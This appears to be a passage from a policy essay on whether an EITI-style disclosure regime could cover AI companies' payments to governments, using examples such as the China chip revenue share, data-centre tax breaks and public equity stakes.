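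A common objection to this comparison is that AI companies, unlike oil states, must keep spending to stay ahead. Anthropic has committed to $895.4bn of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan. That is more than thirteen years of its revenue at the latest quarterly rate. A company in this position can't live off what it already has and ignore everyone else, the way an oil state can live off its oil.

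Drago replies that the comparison concerns incentives, not physical likeness. If the spending goes to chips, electricity and machines, it gives companies no new reason to invest in people. This is a good answer to the objection that AI is not extracted from the ground. It is less convincing against the objection about spending, because competition changes incentives too. Companies that compete for customers have to offer lower prices or better products, and ordinary people gain from that as long as they have money to spend. Whether they will have it depends on how much work AI replaces, which the comparison with oil cannot settle.

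If Drago and Laine are right, disclosure could at least give a warning. They suggest looking at where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Separate figures for AI companies' taxes would show whether a country was coming to depend on them in the same way, but would not restore the bargaining power its citizens had lost.

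### Who owns the resource

In most countries, with the United States the main exception, the state legally owns underground minerals, regardless of who owns the land above them. A royalty is therefore payment for a public asset, and citizens who ask how much the oil sold for are asking about their own property. The EITI is based on this idea, and an AI version would need a different basis.

Training data is the most popular candidate for AI's equivalent of oil. Millions of people wrote the text from which models learn, and nobody can say how much each page contributed, so a payment to the public as a whole seems more practical than millions of small payments to individuals. But much of this text already has owners. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers, rather than any treasury, $1.5bn to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, about $3,000 a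 book. Text also differs from oil in that it isn't used up, so many companies can train on the same article. And the writers live all over the world, so it is unclear which government would collect on their behalf.

None of this rules out public ownership, because ownership is partly a legal decision. Governments declared the radio spectrum a public resource, and the United Kingdom raised £22.5bn in 2000 by auctioning licences for mobile networks. However, a regulator that can keep a phone company off a frequency would struggle to take back text that companies everywhere have already copied.

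Another argument for a public claim on AI profits is that governments, including Canada's, paid for much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's models. The economist Mariana Mazzucato has argued that states that fund risky research should keep a share of the returns. That is a reasonable policy for future grants, but the claim is weak for past research, because governments let anyone use the results without conditions and already share in the profits through ordinary taxes.

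Land and electricity give the public its strongest claim to AI profits, because governments own or regulate much of both and the supply at any one place is limited. But they make up a small part of what AI is worth. A data centre that holds 50,000 GPUs and draws 100 megawatts around the clock would spend $53m a year on electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. If customers rent the chips for 70% of the hours in the year, they pay $920m at $3 per chip per hour, or $307m at $1. A government that raised the price of electricity by half would collect only $26m of that revenue.

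In principle it could charge the whole $307m and the company would still cover its costs, but the company would probably build in another country.

### Contracts with governments, and what can move

The economist Raymond Vernon observed in 1971 that a mining company loses its strong bargaining position once it has built a mine, because it can't easily withdraw the money it has invested. Governments have often raised taxes at that point. They have less opportunity to do this with a data centre. Chips and servers are a large part of its cost and need replacing after several years, so the company can soon install the next generation elsewhere. It can also move much of the computing to another site almost immediately, unless the law requires data to stay in the country.

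Companies can move profits between countries even more easily than computing. Suppose a local subsidiary owns a data centre that costs $1bn a year to run, and its foreign parent pays it those costs plus 8%. The subsidiary's taxable profit is $80m, however much the parent earns from the models that run there. At a tax rate of 25%, the host government receives $20m.

Even the reported location of a sale depends on how the company defines location. In 2025 NVIDIA switched from reporting sales by customers' billing addresses to reporting them by the country of customers' headquarters, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Singapore disappeared from the breakdown, although the company does significant business there. Neither method shows where the chips end up. The SEC has begun an inquiry into NVIDIA's accounting, but it is unclear whether the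 inquiry concerns this change.

The history of oil contracts is more helpful for understanding what happens when a government negotiates with a much better-informed company. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares Western oil companies in the 20th-century Middle East with companies that now sell "sovereign AI", NVIDIA's term for a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Aramco, then an American company, described its work in Saudi Arabia as a partnership that would modernise the country, and NVIDIA describes its deals with governments in similar terms. In both cases the government provides land and resources in return for technology and prestige.

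The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, is a relevant example for disclosure. When Iran disputed its share of the profits, the company negotiated over royalty formulas so technical that they kept larger questions, such as who should control the oil, out of the discussion. New kinds of contract in the 1970s gave producing countries more formal authority, but a country that could not scrutinise a company's operations often had only token control. Nigeria's loss on its 1993 oil contracts fits this pattern.

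Yew and colleagues also describe two ways the comparison fails. Oil companies came to buy a resource that the host country had, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing one. Only some countries have oil, while sellers of sovereign AI say that every country can produce its own AI. The first difference matters a great deal for an EITI-style scheme because the main payment in a sovereign AI deal may run from the government to the company, and a register of what companies pay would leave it out. Yew and colleagues warn that the role of supplier can also hide what a company receives, and they recommend tracing data as a resource and measuring how much technology a country actually gains. Their evidence, which comes from historical studies and companies' own publicity, shows similar language and bargaining positions but doesn't establish that any government has lost money on an AI deal.

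### Where the analogy fits best

The Gulf states are the closest match among governments. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates control land, cheap energy and large local AI companies, and oil already makes them less dependent on taxpayers. Both are working with American companies on AI infrastructure, and neither belongs to the EITI. But they are probably still spending more on AI than they earn from it.

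Poorer countries negotiating over a single large data centre also resemble the EITI's usual members. One ministry may negotiate land, electricity and tax with one foreign company, with few people able to check the terms. The sums, however, are likely to be much smaller than for a big mine.

Taiwan earns well over a fifth of its export income from chips, enough to meet the EITI's test of resource dependence. But its largest chip manufacturer publishes audited accounts, and its government is elected and taxes a broad population. AI profits are largest in the United States, but the comparison with oil and mining fits it poorly because its government has many other sources of revenue and its biggest AI companies are publicly traded.

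In the AI supply chain, the comparison with oil and mining rents fits exactly for the copper, cobalt and other minerals in chips and data centres, which the EITI already covers in its member countries. It fits next best for data-centre sites and their electricity, because the public has a clear claim to them and the contracts resemble mining deals. Chip design has the largest rents but little connection to publicly owned resources. The comparison fits independent model developers worst, because they currently have little or no profit to share and can run their models in many countries.

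## What an AI version would disclose, and who has proposed something like it

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) seems to be the only published work that brings the EITI and AI together. It suggests AI risks that oil and mining companies could report under headings that match the EITI's. Under payments to governments, for example, a company could report errors that automated systems made in its tax compliance. Nobody seems to have worked out what AI companies themselves would report about their dealings with governments. But money and other benefits already pass between the two, and several proposals contain parts of such a report.

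### A share of chip sales to China

In August 2025 NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licences. This resembles a mining royalty, since each company pays a share of its sales for permission that only the state can give.

The legal basis was weak. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for processing export licences. Fortune (2025) reported that NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors the government expected its 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. According to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Raises Concerns Over 15% China Sales Fee Lawsuit*, Kress also said that NVIDIA could sell under its licences without paying until a regulation appeared. NVIDIA had nothing to share at that point, because its latest quarterly revenue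 included no sales to China of the chip in question, the H20, according to another Fortune (2025) report. How much either company paid later, if anything, is unclear.

The terms changed in December 2025, when Donald Trump allowed sales of a more powerful chip, the H200. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers a year later that Trump had first asked for 50% of the proceeds, Huang had suggested 15%, and Trump had decided on 25%. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reported this from the transcript. The two men settled the rate between themselves. On $10bn of sales, the difference between 50% and 25% is $2.5bn.

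Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that NVIDIA's top lawyer, Tim Teter, had warned the company that handing its profits to the government had no legal basis. Meeks said the administration then devised a 25% tariff instead (The Intellectualist, 2026, *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*). This is a political opponent's summary of a closed interview, but it fits how the trade works. The chips come from Taiwan and pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, so the government can charge a duty when they arrive instead of a tax on exports, which is forbidden.

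The public knows the 25% duty rate on H200s but not how much the duty has raised, because the Treasury's monthly statement gives customs duties as a single total. The best figures on the trade itself came out in November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish licence records. They showed requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. At an illustrative $25,000 each, they would bring in $14.5bn, and the government's 25% share would be $3.6bn.

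That money may never arrive. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are labeled "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August.

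An EITI-style report would set the company's licensed sales beside the duty collected on them. Suppose a chip company reports $2bn of such sales in a quarter. At 25% the government should receive $500m, but customs officials record $410m. Tracing the $90m gap might turn up two causes:

- Chips worth $200m entered the country in the previous quarter, so $50m of duty is in the earlier figures.
- The other chips sold for $1.8bn, but the company declared a value of $1.64bn when it imported them, which lowered the duty by $40m.

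The $50m is only a matter of timing. The $40m means the government's real share is 23% of sales, not the 25% it announced.

NVIDIA's published regional sales are based on where the customer has its headquarters, so they would be a poor starting point for this comparison. Most of the H200s that ByteDance and Tencent may buy must stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. A chip in a Malaysian data centre could therefore count as a Chinese sale. The report would need its own figure for each licence.

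### Tax breaks for data centres

Governments also give up money to attract AI companies. Most US states exempt data centres from sales tax on servers and other equipment. Good Jobs First, a Washington group that tracks subsidies to companies, found in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100m a year to data-centre tax breaks. In under two years, Texas raised its estimate of a single year's loss from $130m to $1bn. Some states publish no estimate, so nobody knows the national total. Under US public accounting rules, state and local governments are supposed to report revenue lost to tax abatement agreements, but they don't have to name the companies that benefit.

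Suppose a company spends $750m a year on servers for a data centre in a state with an 8% sales tax. The state waives the tax, worth $60m, and the company pays the county $20m in property tax. A report limited to payments would show $20m paid and $20m received. A report that also covered tax breaks would show that the company had paid a quarter of the $80m it would have owed without the waiver.

The $60m isn't necessarily a loss, because without the exemption the company might have built elsewhere and paid nothing. If *q* is the chance that it would have built here anyway, the public can expect *q* × $80m in tax without the exemption and $20m with it. Counting only these taxes, the public gains from the exemption if *q* is below 25%. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) concludes that how quickly a data centre gets power affects its returns more than tax incentives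 do. That suggests *q* is often well above 25% where a site has electricity to spare.

The current EITI Standard already includes effective tax rates, incentives and deductions among its revenue disclosures, according to UK EITI (2024), the British branch of the initiative. An AI version would have to make disclosure of the waived tax compulsory, by company and by site, and cover local as well as national governments.

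An AI version would also have to publish earlier than the EITI does. Clements (2026), in *Engines of progress or machines of exploitation?*, cites a report that Meta hid its identity from Dutch local authorities until they had finished negotiating over the country's largest planned data centre. Clements wants transparency to be a condition of such agreements, since safeguards are much harder to add once a company has signed and invested. An annual report like the EITI's would reach residents a year or two after the council had agreed the terms.

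### Shares instead of cash

Governments can also take a stake in a company. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9bn, using grant money it had already awarded the company. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a levy that AI companies would pay in shares, and press reports described a possible public stake of 5% in OpenAI. Neither seems to have taken effect. According to Cameron, Trump told the New York Post in December that he had thought about a stake in NVIDIA, but Semafor reported that he had not yet raised it with the company.

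Some people would go further. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that both developers began as a reaction against corporate AI and then gave in to the same market pressures. (This Sanders is Nathan, a co-author of the essay, not the senator.)

A report of cash payments would leave out a shareholding almost entirely. A 5% stake in a company worth $1tn is worth $50bn, but if the company pays no dividend, the government receives nothing from it that year. The EITI's rules for state-owned companies are more useful here because they require a country to disclose how much of each company the state owns and what rules govern the money passing between the state and the company, as EITI Suriname explains. For an AI company, the entry would also need to include the price the government paid, its voting rights, and the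 official who exercises them.

The main objection to public stakes is that a government that owns part of a company has a reason to regulate it less. A safety rule that cut the value of that $1tn company by 10% would cost the government $5bn on its shares.

But the government already has an interest in the company's profits through tax. At a rate of 21%, it receives $21 of every $100 of profit, and a 5% stake entitles it to about $4 of the remaining $79, which increases its interest by about a fifth. Several model developers make losses and pay little or no profit tax, and for them the shares could be nearly all of the government's direct financial interest. The objection to a government stake is therefore strongest for the companies whose models most need independent scrutiny. Norway, which owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, reduces the problem by assigning ownership and safety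 regulation to different bodies. Publishing the stake would at least let citizens see the conflict of interest when a regulator delays a rule.

### The nearest disclosure proposals

The proposal closest in content is meant for tax authorities. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that they need reports that separately list a company's revenue from AI used in the country, its payments for cloud computing and for running models, its royalties for access to models, and its income from related companies. In the earlier example of a subsidiary that turned $500m of subscriptions into $10m of taxable profit, such a report would show tax officials, though not necessarily the public, the $480m that went to the parent.

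Valenti's *The Intelligence Dividend* proposes a levy combined with a public ledger. Large AI data centres would pay a few dollars per megawatt-hour of electricity, or about half a cent per GPU-hour, into a permanent fund. If profits became very large, the most successful companies would add a share of them, and the fund would pay every citizen an equal dividend. At $2.50 per megawatt-hour, a 100-megawatt data centre running around the clock would pay $2.2m a year. If data centres across the United States used 300 million megawatt-hours, the levy would raise $750m, or roughly $2 per resident. Any meaningful dividend would therefore have to come almost entirely from the share of profits, which is much harder to measure than electricity use.

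The electricity levy has one great advantage for disclosure because anyone with the meter readings could check the payment without relying on the company's accounts. A utility meters the power and has its own reasons to count it accurately.

Nick Vincent has proposed a tax that would give AI companies a financial reason to disclose. A government would presume that part of a company's rent came from data belonging to the public, and would tax that part unless the company could account for its data. In Vincent's example, a system earns $10bn a year in rent and the presumed public share is half, so the taxable amount is $5bn. If the company shows that half of the data that contributed to the system's abilities came from licensed or similar sources, the taxable amount falls to $2.5bn. At a tax rate of 20%, the company would save $500m. The difficulty is that someone has to measure how much each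 source contributed, and companies would have an incentive to exaggerate the contribution of the data they had licensed.

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss run the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council in New York. Using company accounting as their model, they want AI companies to publish, in a standard form, the measurements the companies already use to run their products and make money from them. These disclosures would help outsiders see how commercial pressure shapes an AI service, but they concern companies' conduct towards users more than their payments to governments.

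In June 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, the proposal with the name most similar to EITI's. Companies would measure and disclose the carbon they emit and the water and land they use (Fortune, 2026). The initiative doesn't cover money. Participation is voluntary, according to PYMNTS, so a company can ignore the request, whereas a mining company in an EITI country is supposed to report.

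### What stock market filings reveal

The companies' investors may get more information than any of these proposals would provide. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing made public its sales, losses and spending commitments, while the press reported OpenAI's figures.

Filings now also contain something close to an EITI disclosure. For financial years beginning after 15 December 2024, US accounting rules require listed companies to disclose the income tax they paid to the federal government, the states, and foreign governments. They must also name each jurisdiction that received at least 5% of the total. A company that paid $2bn worldwide would have to name every country that received $100m or more.

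A country that received $60m would not appear, even if that were a large sum for its treasury, because the accounting rules measure a payment against the company's total tax bill. An EITI group can instead consider what is significant for the country. The filings also contain only the company's account of the payment, which no government confirms. The rule covers only income tax, so the filings would omit the chip tariff, the property tax on a data centre and the sales tax that a state had waived.

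### What a report could look like

An AI payment report would have to cover money moving in both directions. This is an invented entry for one company's business in one country over a year:

| | Company reports | Government reports |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits | $45m paid | $45m received |
| Property tax on two data centres | $20m paid | $20m received |
| Sales tax waived on servers | $60m saved | $52m waived |
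| Sales of AI services to government | $150m received | $150m paid |
| Donation at an official's request | $5m paid | No record |

If the report covered only taxes paid, it would show $65m on each side and no discrepancy. The $8m difference in waived tax might come from an official estimate that used last year's server prices. Subtracting the government's $150m of purchases from the taxes would be wrong, because the government received a service in return, but readers could ask whether it paid a fair price.

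Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026), citing testimony under oath by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reports that the White House asked the company in October 2025 for $25m towards Trump's new ballroom, while its chip sales to China depended on the president's decision. NVIDIA paid and asked to remain anonymous. Trump approved the sales of its H200 chips two months later. The timing doesn't prove that the donation influenced the approval, but citizens would want to know about such a payment. The EITI Standard requires companies to disclose social spending that a law or contract imposes on them, but only encourages them to disclose voluntary spending. An AI version should require companies to disclose any gift that an official requests, whoever receives it.

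**Who reports.** Chip designers, data-centre owners and model developers would each need to report, since profits and tax breaks arise at different points in the chain. A fairly short list of companies could cover much of the industry. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have about two-thirds of the data-centre power capacity in a ranking of the top 15, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). Companies would report separately on each data centre or export licence, the equivalent of a mining project, and would do so under the parent company's name so that none could hide behind an unfamiliar subsidiary.

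The government's half is harder to obtain. US law forbids tax officials to publish a company's tax return without the company's consent. When the United States belonged to the EITI, only a minority of the companies it asked agreed to report their income tax. Congress would have to change the law or make consent a condition of some benefit.

An independent auditor could compare what companies report paying with what governments report receiving, as in EITI reconciliation, and use electricity meters and customs records as a third source. The auditor would need a legal right to those records. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) describes officials who hold environmental figures for AI data centres across Europe and refuse to release them. The journalists could complain under a treaty on access to environmental information, but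 no such treaty covers tax records.

Companies have a fair case for keeping some details secret. If a chip maker paid a 25% duty of $625m on a licence for 100,000 chips, a competitor could work out that each chip cost $25,000. Delaying publication by a year would make that price much less useful, and EITI data are often older than that. The national security case for secrecy is stronger for the location of military computing or the identity of intelligence customers than for the amount of tax a company paid.

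Governments may claim much wider secrecy. Before Huang testified, a White House lawyer urged Huang's team to consider how public disclosure could affect foreign policy or national security, according to the Politico article that Cameron cites. Yet less than two weeks earlier, Mast had published the names of Chinese buyers and the number of chips they could buy. An AI version would need someone outside the ministry concerned to decide what to withhold, and the report would have to state that information had been withheld.

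Poorer countries often join the EITI to reassure lenders and investors, but the countries that earn most from AI have little need to do so. A company that disclosed alone might lose data centre sites to competitors, just as the first oil companies to endorse the EITI lost ground in corrupt markets. The UN initiative relies on the hope that openness will calm opposition to data centres. That may persuade a company to publish its water use, but it is a weak reason to publish a generous tax break, since doing so could increase opposition.

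Governments have more influence when a company wants something from them. A state could grant tax exemptions only to data centres that publish the taxes they pay and the exemptions they receive, and the federal government could attach a similar condition to chip export licences. Clements reports that more than 40 cities, including London, Chicago and Nairobi, have signed a pact on standards for data centres. They could add financial disclosure to it. If only one city required disclosure, a company might build in the next one, so a rule covering a whole state or country would be harder to avoid.
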